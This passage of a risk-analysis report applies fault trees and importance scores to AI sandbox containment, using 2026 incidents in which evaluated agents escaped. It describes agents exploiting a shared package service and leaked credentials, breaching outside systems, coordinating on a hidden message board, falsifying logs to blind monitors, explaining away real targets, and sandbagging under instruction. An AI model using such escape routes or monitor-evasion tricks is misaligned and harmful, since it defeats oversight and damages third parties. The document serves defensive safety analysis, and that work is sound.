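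The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but 200 runs by the same model may try much the same things. Varying the models, instructions and budgets would make the 200 runs more informative.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. Apollo found that Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore treated low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about the model's alignment.

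Hiding a test from the agent is difficult. In 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

If a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, dividing the observed rate of misbehavior by the share of runs without suspicion gives a rough estimate of the true rate. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of Apollo's 10,000 baseline runs. If it suspected a test in 50.6% of them, the corrected rate would be 0.34%. For a model that suspected a test in 90% of runs, the corrected rate would be ten times the observed rate. The correction would be larger if the model did not always write down its suspicions.

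The bias can also go the other way. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 12% figure would overstate how often it would attack real targets. AISI has not yet determined whether this was the reason.

Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test is risky because it can remove some of the most important runs. In the replays, it would have removed some in which Mythos 5 justified attacks by wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated, and the model never mistook a simulated target for a real one. On OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had said it suspected a test. Awareness of the test therefore does not seem to explain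 Astra's better score.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested should matter less in tests of barriers, because the testers openly tell it to escape. The remaining danger is that a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. A developer who assigns a barrier a low failure probability because agents failed to break it is also assuming that the agents tried as hard as they could.

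## What containment incidents show about barriers

In the summer of 2026, agents from several developers broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Unlike tests of a single barrier, these incidents show which safeguards failed together, in what order, and how long people took to notice. All of them occurred in evaluations with some safety filters switched off, so they are better evidence about research environments than about the products customers use.

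### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best documented incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package service that OpenAI hosted for many workloads. They eventually compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

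| Date (2026) | Event | Barrier concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service. Around the same time an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access. | Shared service, monitoring |
| 26 June | Starting from a credential that many workloads share, agents gain administrator rights over the service. | Shared service, credential isolation |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. | Monitoring |
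| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential from new workloads and resumes the evaluations. | Shared service, credential isolation |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service. | Shared service |
| 9 July | An agent takes control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tries to connect directly. The outbound controls refuse it. | Egress filter (held) |
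| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face. | |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, a day later, to link its agents to the attack. | Monitoring |

Three events from the worked tree occurred here: an attempt (A), failed monitoring (M) and the takeover of a shared service (S). The egress filter blocked the agent's direct connection, and the agent got out through the package service instead.

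In the worked tree, a captured service is no use to an agent unless credential isolation (C) fails as well. That roughly fits what happened in June, when the shared credential was the agents' first step towards administrator rights. It doesn't fit July. OpenAI had by then taken the shared credential away from new workloads, and agents still got out, because the service could fetch things from the internet itself. The cut set was therefore A-M-S, which the worked tree lacks. Adding it gives

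Top event = A · M · (E + S + C · V)

The cut set A-M-C-S drops out because it is no longer minimal. With the same illustrative inputs, the escape probability rises from 0.000305 to 0.00065, or about one escape in 1,500 runs, and the scores change considerably.

| Barrier | FV, original tree | FV, new branch | RAW, original tree | RAW, new branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
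| Credential isolation | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Shared service | 0.48 | 0.76 | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| Egress filter | 0.32 | 0.14 | 32.8 | 15.4 |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 0.19 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

Although no input has changed, credential isolation falls from second place by FV to joint last, and the shared package service moves into second. The service also rises to tie with the filter by RAW, because losing either one now opens a way out. A developer who relied on the original tree would have sent staff to look for forgotten tokens while the service alone provided a complete way out.

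An analyst could have drawn this branch before July, because the service existed to fetch packages from outside. But analysts can easily overlook that a component they list as a barrier is also a connection.

Credentials did matter later in the attack, though they were not OpenAI's. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. A developer's credential isolation protects only the developer's own secrets, so it does not stop an agent from using keys that other people have exposed.

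The egress filter had a different kind of gap. Some workloads could browse the web through a cache that OpenAI controlled, and on 26 May agents used this permitted channel in a way nobody had intended, to create and write to repositories on Hugging Face. A tree that treats the filter as either working or failed does not represent this well, and an analyst would do better to add a separate event for the misuse of a permitted channel.

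### Alerts without a lasting stop

Under the definition of the top event used here, the first escape took place on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had three warnings in between: its own team's observation in late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage in early July. Each time, a person or system detected the activity, but no response ended it. Stopping the June run would not have directly prevented the attack, which came from later runs, but it might have led OpenAI to examine the package service eight days sooner.

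The response on 5 July was much firmer but still failed. OpenAI's leaders for detection and response either did not yet know about the message board that agents had improvised inside the service or did not see why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. When the next alert came on 19 July, Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion, shut the agents out and published an account of it.

A more sensitive detector would have helped little if staff had still made the same decisions. This gives analysts a reason to split M into failure to detect, failure to recognise what an alert means, and failure to stop the activity permanently. The developer can then see which failure accounts for most of monitoring's importance.

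The repair in early July also provides evidence about S, because agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about, and the agents found others. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) criticises the company for rebuilding the service without also fixing a known flaw in its operating system that was already weeks old. A developer should let an agent attack a repaired service before entering a lower failure probability for it in the tree.

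### Agents that helped one another

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 agents joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined.

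The worked tree covers one agent in one run, so it has no event for help from other runs. Once one agent had found a way out and posted it, the others did not need to find it themselves. Their outcomes were therefore not independent, and counting 700 participants as 700 separate defeats of the same barrier would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

The review also found that agents had learned to make the record of a command differ from the command they had run, which could make a monitor that relies on those records unreliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained falsified entries, though every case the researchers saw was a small, obvious test. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless the monitors use a different record from the one the researchers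 received.

Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response because these were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also chose the dates they examined, and they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Most of the barrier-by-barrier account above therefore depends on OpenAI's own investigation.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

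AISI discovered its own incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had been comparing two simulated networks as tests of hacking ability, in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

That is a rate of 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent runs would, so the uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests.

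The average also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%.

With internet access open, there was effectively no egress filter, which is the condition RAW describes. But AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so M was close to 1 as well. With both barriers gone, the escape probability in the tree is A, which has an illustrative value of 0.05.

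The 8.2% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often agents in this test tried something forbidden when almost nothing blocked them. Its closeness to 0.05 is a coincidence. The figure doesn't give a RAW for the filter either, because AISI has not published a rate for the same models on the same tasks with the filter in place.

Monitoring failed differently at AISI than at OpenAI. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual data leaving its systems until the morning of 28 July. Staff then ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. OpenAI, by contrast, had early warnings but did not act on them effectively. A single number for M would hide this difference, even though the two failures need different remedies. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, while OpenAI mainly needed a rule about when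 to halt.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines, so the incident is no evidence that they are hard to escape. An agent that already has internet access has little reason to try. It was people outside AISI who limited the harm. A volunteer software maintainer rejected malicious code an agent had submitted, and a member of the public who was suspicious of some code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

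### Connections that were open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The evaluations ran in an environment operated by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

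The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

These cases do not quite match the cut set A-M-E. The filter and monitoring both failed, but Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Claude was looking for a fictional target, came across real systems, and mostly took them for part of the exercise. A fault tree that begins with an escape attempt would omit this route, so it needs another event in which an agent strays outside because nothing prevents it.

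This new branch contains only the filter and monitoring, so it makes the filter more important relative to the other barriers. Suppose that, in the original worked tree, an agent with an open connection strayed outside in one run in 20, in addition to the runs with a deliberate attempt. With these illustrative inputs, the filter's FV would rise from 0.32 to 0.49, ahead of the shared service, which would fall to 0.36, and just behind credential isolation at 0.51.

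Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It reviewed most evaluations only after they had run, and checked only a sample of them, so a single configuration error was enough to expose outside systems. Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier that blocks attempts to probe or leave the environment, and it asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

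According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 similarly breached another organisation during a hacking exercise, after a misconfiguration by Irregular left internet access open. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The website Noqta also reports a second OpenAI incident in an Irregular environment, in which the connection was again open and the model mistook a real website for its target.

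Three developers had trouble with environments from the same supplier, so their incidents are not independent observations of how often egress filtering fails, even if the errors differed in detail.

### The missing denominator

The next table compares the four main incidents. It counts Anthropic's disclosure as one, because the cause was the same each time.

| Incident | Direct egress filter | Shared service | Monitoring | Runs involved |
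|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Held | Failed | Early alerts, no lasting stop | About 700 agents, total unpublished |
| AISI | Absent by choice | No known role | Alert after about three days | 10 of 122 |
| Anthropic | Absent by mistake | No known role | Found in a later review | 6 of 141,006 |
| Meta | Absent by mistake | No known role | Did not prevent the breach | Unpublished |

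Importance scores taken straight from this table would rank the barriers quite differently from the worked tree. The cut-set form of FV is the share of escapes in which a barrier had failed, so monitoring would score 100%, the egress filter 75% and the shared service 25%. Credential isolation and virtual-machine isolation would score zero, since no escape required either to fail.

Four incidents are too few to be conclusive. Even if they were independent, a count of three out of four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 19% to 99%, and a count of zero with a share as high as 53%. Monitoring scores four out of four partly by definition, because a table like this leaves out any agent that somebody stops in time.

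RAW needs information that the incidents do not contain. For the egress filter it can be written as

RAW = share of escapes with the filter down / share of all runs with the filter down

In the worked tree this is 0.328 / 0.01, or 32.8. The incidents give a rough numerator of 0.75, but nobody has published the denominator. If developers left the connection open in 1% of comparable runs, the filter's RAW would be 75. If they left it open in half, the RAW would be 1.5, too low to count as significant at a nuclear plant. Both rates are conceivable, since AISI describes open access as common practice in evaluations of this kind, while Anthropic says that most of its own cybersecurity evaluations have no connection.

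OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents it had launched, so Wijk and colleagues could say only that it was at least tens of thousands. The share that joined the attack on Hugging Face would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000.

Anthropic did publish a total, but its rate is still hard to interpret. Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, about 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate. But the total covers every reviewed run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the connection may have been properly closed in most of them. If it was open in only 73 runs, the rate among those would match AISI's, and if it was open in 6,000, the rate would be 0.1%. The first case would suggest a good filter and a reckless agent, and the second a poor filter and a fairly cautious agent.

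The incident rate depends just as much on which records are reviewed. The earlier review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. In a later and much wider search, Anthropic counted four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, or one in 2.3 million. The second rate is 49 times lower because the search included far more material, much of which may have offered little opportunity for an incident, and not because the models had become that much safer.

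Which incidents become public also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic started its review because of a disclosure by OpenAI, and Anthropic's own victims had noticed nothing. Green points out that outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites. A developer that keeps good records and regularly publishes incidents will appear to have more of them than one that never checks. Blocked attempts, which would show a barrier working, are even less likely to be published.

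An incident is strong evidence that a path exists but weak evidence of how likely it is. The OpenAI case justifies adding the branch A-M-S to any tree with a similar package service, but it is not enough to determine whether S should be 0.05 or 0.5. Estimating probabilities from incidents would require developers to report how many runs had each barrier in place, how many of those runs included an attempt, and how many of those attempts each barrier stopped.

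### Model failure or poor sandboxing

Experts disagree about what went wrong. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasizes human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Developers built agents to find exploits and placed them in flawed or permissive environments. On this view, the priority is to build better environments.

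Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried about the models. Agents from several developers took unauthorised routes, even though the developers had strong commercial reasons to train them not to. Hobbhahn thinks this suggests a persistent problem that is not limited to one company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together because the containment failures were so different, but sees a lack of monitoring as the one failure they had in common.

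In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. By the end of August, it described them as a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

Preventing either the attempt or the failure of the barriers would have prevented a deliberate escape, so the fault tree cannot show who is to blame. In practice, developers need to know which of the two they can change, and by how much.

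Some evidence supports Hobbhahn. In AISI's test, agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI found that its research model increasingly probed infrastructure outside its task over one of the training runs that produced it, and was sometimes rewarded for it. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. The comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that training can affect how far an incident goes.

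In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This finding does not clearly support either side of the argument, because setting an impossible task is a human mistake that raises the probability of an escape attempt without weakening any barrier. People usually treat that probability as a property of the model. If attempts to escape followed the same pattern as the discussions, removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented roughly nine in ten of them, but OpenAI would also have lost the hardest part of its test.

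## Barriers that fail together and agents that choose their route

The scores in the worked tree assume that barriers fail independently and that an agent tries every route. The incidents of summer 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions. Dropping either one changes what the scores mean and sometimes how the barriers rank.

### One cause that disables two barriers

Engineers often describe common-cause failure with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure probability q into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every component in a group together. The rest comes from causes that affect only that component. For two identical components, the probability that both fail is approximately

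Both fail = β × q + [(1 − β) × q]²

Suppose a developer puts a second egress filter behind the first, and each fails in 1% of attempts. If the filters were independent, both would fail in one attempt in 10,000. With an illustrative β of 0.1, both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 times as often. In the worked tree, the second filter would still cut the escape risk by 29%, compared with 32% if the two were independent, because most of the remaining risk comes from the indirect route.

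*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, explains that a common cause failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, a shared feature that lets the cause reach all the components. For containment barriers, the coupling factor could be an administrator account, a hosting platform or a supplier. The method gives each group with a common coupling factor its own β. However, a barrier may belong to several groups, so the analyst risks counting the same failure twice.

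A single β also works poorly for barriers as different as the egress filter and monitoring, because a shared cause could account for a large part of one barrier's failures and hardly any of the other's. An analyst can instead add the shared cause to the tree as a basic event. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software that does this for aircraft and similar systems. The user names a shared cause, such as debris from a burst engine, and specifies which faults it triggers and whether they occur together or one after another.

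Let X be an illustrative 0.001 chance, per attempt, that one compromise disables both egress filtering and monitoring. The tree becomes

Top event = A · (X + M · (E + C · (S + V)))

Without X, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.0061. Adding X, and allowing for the small overlap, gives 0.0071. Multiplying by 0.05 gives an escape probability of 0.000355, or one escape in about 2,800 runs. This is 16% higher than before. (If the original 0.01 and 0.2 already included the shared compromise, the rise would be 13%.)

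| Event | FV, original | FV, with X | RAW, original | RAW, with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 0.86 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Credential isolation | 0.67 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Shared service | 0.48 | 0.41 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Egress filter | 0.32 | 0.28 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 0.19 | 0.16 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Shared compromise (X) | – | 0.14 | – | 141 |

The barriers keep their order. X has the lowest FV in the table but by far the highest RAW, seven times the threshold of 20 that nuclear plants use for common-cause events. Monitoring no longer has an FV of 1, because even a monitor that never misses anything is useless once it is switched off.

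Eliminating X would cut the risk by 14%, about as much as halving the filter's own failure probability. It may also be much cheaper, if it requires only a separate administrator account for the monitoring system.

The probability of X is hard to estimate. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines how nuclear analysts estimate such probabilities from plant records. On average, about 2% of failure events in a pair of components disable both. When the cause is extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, the share is 22%. If the same shares applied to the filter's failures, X would be about 0.0002 or 0.0022, and the escape probability would rise by 3% or 36%.

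The higher share may be the better guide, since an agent's attempt puts stress on several barriers at once. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should model stress failures as consequences of the event that caused the stress, not as random failures. For containment, this would mean estimating X for a determined attempt rather than for ordinary operation. The data in their review are also poor. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, and the review recommends excluding such estimates from future datasets.

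### Importance scores for linked failures

Adding an event works when one cause disables several barriers, but other links are gradual. *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance* (Andrews and Lunt, 2024) uses the example of a cooling system where two pumps share the load, so when one fails, the other works harder and is more likely to fail. Two heat exchangers are linked through maintenance, because engineers replace both whenever either breaks.

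To score such components, Andrews and Lunt extend Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2), which Andrews and Tolo published in 2023. D2T2 divides the tree into independent modules, keeping linked events together. It solves modules of independent events with a decision diagram. For linked events, it uses a Markov model or a Petri net, both of which track how a group of components moves between states over time. It then feeds the results back into the tree.

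An analyst can find a component's Birnbaum importance by multiplying its importance within its module by that module's importance within the next, and so on up to the whole tree. In the original worked tree, the shared service has an importance of 0.98 within the gate it shares with virtual-machine isolation. That gate has an importance of 0.3 within the indirect route, that route has 0.99 within the open-route gate, and the open-route gate has 0.01 within the whole tree. The product is 0.0029, the same as before.

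This shortcut fails inside a module with linked events, because learning that one component has failed changes the probability that the others have failed. Andrews and Lunt therefore return to the definition, separating the states in which the component has failed from those in which it works and calculating the top-event probability for each group. With X in the worked tree, the filter and monitoring have four joint states.

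| State | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Both work | 0.791 |
| Only monitoring fails | 0.198 |
| Only the filter fails | 0.008 |
| Both fail | 0.003 |

Monitoring fails in 20% of all attempts, but in 27% of attempts where the filter has failed. This method therefore gives the filter a RAW of 38, compared with 28.3 in the previous table.

Which figure applies depends on why the filter is down. If an engineer deliberately switched it off, monitoring is no more likely to be down than usual, and the figure is 28.3. If somebody finds the filter broken and does not know why, the figure is 38, because the same cause may have disabled monitoring. In that second case, staff should check monitoring before they restart any agents.

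FV has a similar ambiguity. Eliminating the filter's own faults would cut the risk by 28%. Protecting it from the shared compromise as well would bring the total reduction to 41%, which gives the filter the same rank as the shared service. A proposal to "perfect" a barrier should therefore state which causes of failure it would remove.

### An agent that takes the next-best route

The original worked tree has three routes out. If we leave aside the attempt and monitoring, the direct route is open with probability 0.01, the route through the shared service with probability 0.015, and the route through the virtual machine with probability 0.006.

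If the agent can try only one route and picks the one most likely to succeed, it goes through the shared service. The escape probability is then 0.00015, about half the original figure. If the developer makes credential isolation perfect, the agent switches to the direct route, and the escape probability falls only to 0.0001. The next table compares this agent with one that tries every route and with one that always uses the shared service, even after the developer has closed it.

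| Barrier made perfect | Tries every route | Always uses the service | Picks the likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Credential isolation | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| Shared service | 48% | 100% | 33% |
| Egress filter | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column shows the mistake an analyst would make by assuming that agents will keep taking the route they were observed taking. Credential isolation and the shared service would each seem to remove the whole risk, but each removes only a third.

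Reducing credential isolation's failure rate from 30% to 20% is enough to remove that third of the risk, because the route through the service is then no likelier to work than the direct one. Further work on credentials does not reduce the risk until the filter improves as well. Improving the filter alone has no benefit either, but it is the best barrier to improve alongside credential isolation. Perfecting both closes every route and removes all the risk, whereas perfecting credential isolation and the shared service removes only 33%.

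The RAW ranking is more stable, keeping its original order even though the scores change. For the agent that picks the likeliest route, the filter's RAW is 67, compared with 20 for the shared service and virtual-machine isolation, 5 for monitoring and 3.3 for credential isolation. This assumes that the agent notices when a barrier is down, because losing the filter would not matter if the agent never tested it.

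Which column is closest to reality probably depends on monitoring. An agent can try every route if a failed attempt has no consequences for it, but it has reason to choose carefully if each attempt risks discovery.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about the same problem for years. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents by risk, using experts' probabilities for each choice a terrorist might make, such as the target and the pathogen. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) summarised the findings of a National Research Council committee on which they had served. The committee objected that the experts had treated these choices like earthquakes or reactor failures. It recommended models that derive the attacker's choices from the attacker's goals and the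 visible defences. The last column of the table above does this for an agent's choice of route.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities. Their formula for risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. They saw no fundamental difference between judging these probabilities and judging those of a natural hazard.

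Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with a small example. An attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, saving 900,000 of those lives if the attacker uses it, or lightly against both, saving 800,000 whichever plan the attacker uses.

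If the attacker knows only these odds, it will choose B. Defending heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 for splitting the defences. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, it will use B 60% of the time and A otherwise. Defending heavily against B still saves an expected 540,000 lives, but splitting the defences now saves 576,000. The better choice therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn before committing itself, even when the defender's own estimates stay the same.

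On this view, the worked tree's OR gates represent an agent that can find out which routes are open, while the last column of the table represents one that knows only the odds. A developer rarely knows which kind of agent it has, so Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the best worst-case result. Apart from monitoring, the best single improvement by this rule is credential isolation or the shared service, since each removes at least a third of the risk with either kind of agent. The best pair is credential isolation with the filter.

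Another of their examples shows how past success rates can mislead. In invented records, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, but elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. The higher rate for A therefore doesn't establish that A is the weakness to fix.

| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
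| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups did better with type B, so if the defender strengthened A and pushed everyone towards B, the success rate within each group would roughly double. Pooling containment records from strong and weak models that favoured different routes could mislead a developer in the same way. Developers should therefore keep each barrier's success rates separate for each model.

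A ranking can become wrong once an attacker reads it. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who sees the defender's list and avoids the top-ranked attacks, because the defender will have prepared for them. An agent could do this only if it had access to the list, which is a good reason to store containment assessments where agents cannot read them.

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied to these criticisms in *Letter to the Editor*. According to Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Ezell and Collins objected that toy examples did not prove the alternative methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have.

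The objection about scale matters little for a tree with five barriers and three routes, because a developer can calculate every case. The argument about missing knowledge is stronger, but AI developers, unlike counterterrorism analysts, can run the same agent many times in a copy of the environment, close one route, and record where it goes next. The results may not hold for the next model, or for a model that suspects it is being tested.

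Parnell's other work also favours modelling the attacker's decisions. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) distinguishes hazards from adversaries who can observe a defender's weaknesses. Parnell said in the paper's Newswise announcement, *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the risk ranking and may understate the risk. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied several methods to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that judging the probability of each attacker decision is complex, especially when the attacker adapts, and that adversary models help break the task into simpler judgements.

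### A thousand runs

An escape probability of 0.000305 sounds small, but developers run agents many times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs of the original worked tree is

1 − (1 − 0.000305)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.26

The same formula gives 95% for 10,000 runs. It assumes that barrier failures in one run are independent of those in other runs, but a flaw in a filter or a forgotten credential usually persists from run to run.

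Suppose each route is either open or closed for all 1,000 runs, and only attempts and monitoring vary from run to run. The chance that some route is open is 3%, and if one is, an escape is almost certain. The chance of at least one escape therefore falls from 26% to 3%, but a developer with an open route should expect about ten escapes. The average number of escapes is the same as before, but the escapes are concentrated among fewer developers.

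Sharing discoveries is worse because it raises the average too. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to work separately passed their findings to one another. In the worked tree, suppose that once an agent takes over the shared service without being stopped by monitoring, every later agent can use it too. The chance of such a takeover is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0005 per run. Afterwards, S is certain, and the escape probability rises tenfold to 0.00307 per run.

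| Assumption about the 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one escape | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 26% | 0.30 |
| Lasting flaws, no sharing | 3% | 0.30 |
| Agents share the service takeover | 41% | 0.89 |

The gap grows with the number of runs. Over 10,000 runs, independent agents would escape about three times, while agents that share the takeover would escape about 25 times.

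Each improvement also has a different effect when agents share discoveries. Over 1,000 runs, a perfect shared service would prevent 82% of escapes with sharing, compared with 48% without it, while a perfect egress filter would prevent 10% instead of 32%. Halving monitoring's failure probability would cut the expected number of escapes by 65% instead of 50%, because stopping the first agent also keeps its discovery from the rest. The developer can get some of the same benefit by resetting shared services between runs and removing places where agents can leave messages.

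### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, objects to this kind of analysis on more basic grounds. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. A chain of failures cannot represent such an accident, as Carlucci and colleagues also objected. For example, when OpenAI's agents wrote to outside repositories through a permitted web cache, the egress rules were working as configured.

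A 2026 essay on losing control of AI, which takes its title from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this view to AI developers. It treats each safeguard as a controller that must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Tampered logs, for instance, would leave a developer unable to see what an agent was doing. The essay adds that an AI agent, unlike most hazards, can act on the people and systems that oversee it.

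The usual reply is that a fault tree can include an interaction once somebody knows about it. The tampered logs make a good test. Suppose that monitoring reads records from inside the agent's virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of the machine can also blind the monitor. No new basic event is necessary. Wherever M appears in the original worked tree, the analyst writes M + V:

Top event = A · (M + V) · (E + C · (S + V))

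With the same illustrative inputs, the escape probability rises by 81%, to 0.00055, and the order by FV changes completely.

| Barrier | FV, original | FV, if a breakout blinds monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Credential isolation | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Shared service | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Egress filter | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Virtual-machine isolation moves from last place to second, ahead of monitoring. The fault tree can easily represent the interaction, so the reply is correct on that point, but nothing in the original tree would have prompted the analyst to add the interaction. Leveson's approach would reveal that the monitor depends on the virtual machine, because it asks what each safeguard senses and who could interfere with it. Moving the records outside the machine would remove that dependence and restore the original scores.

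Some interactions are harder to model in a tree. The essay recommends looking beyond the technical barriers to the managers, regulators and courts that oversee them. A decision to resume an evaluation after an alert depends on what staff have heard, how they interpret it and how much pressure they are under to finish. An analyst could add a basic event for a wrong decision but would struggle to estimate its probability. The same pressure might also have weakened the filter and the monitoring.

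## How rankings change when inputs are uncertain

Even when a tree includes every interaction, a developer will know most of its numerical inputs poorly. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and better evidence would reduce it. In the worked tree, some inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing the order of the barriers, but an error of little more than a factor of two in another input would change it.

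### Inputs that change the total and inputs that change the order

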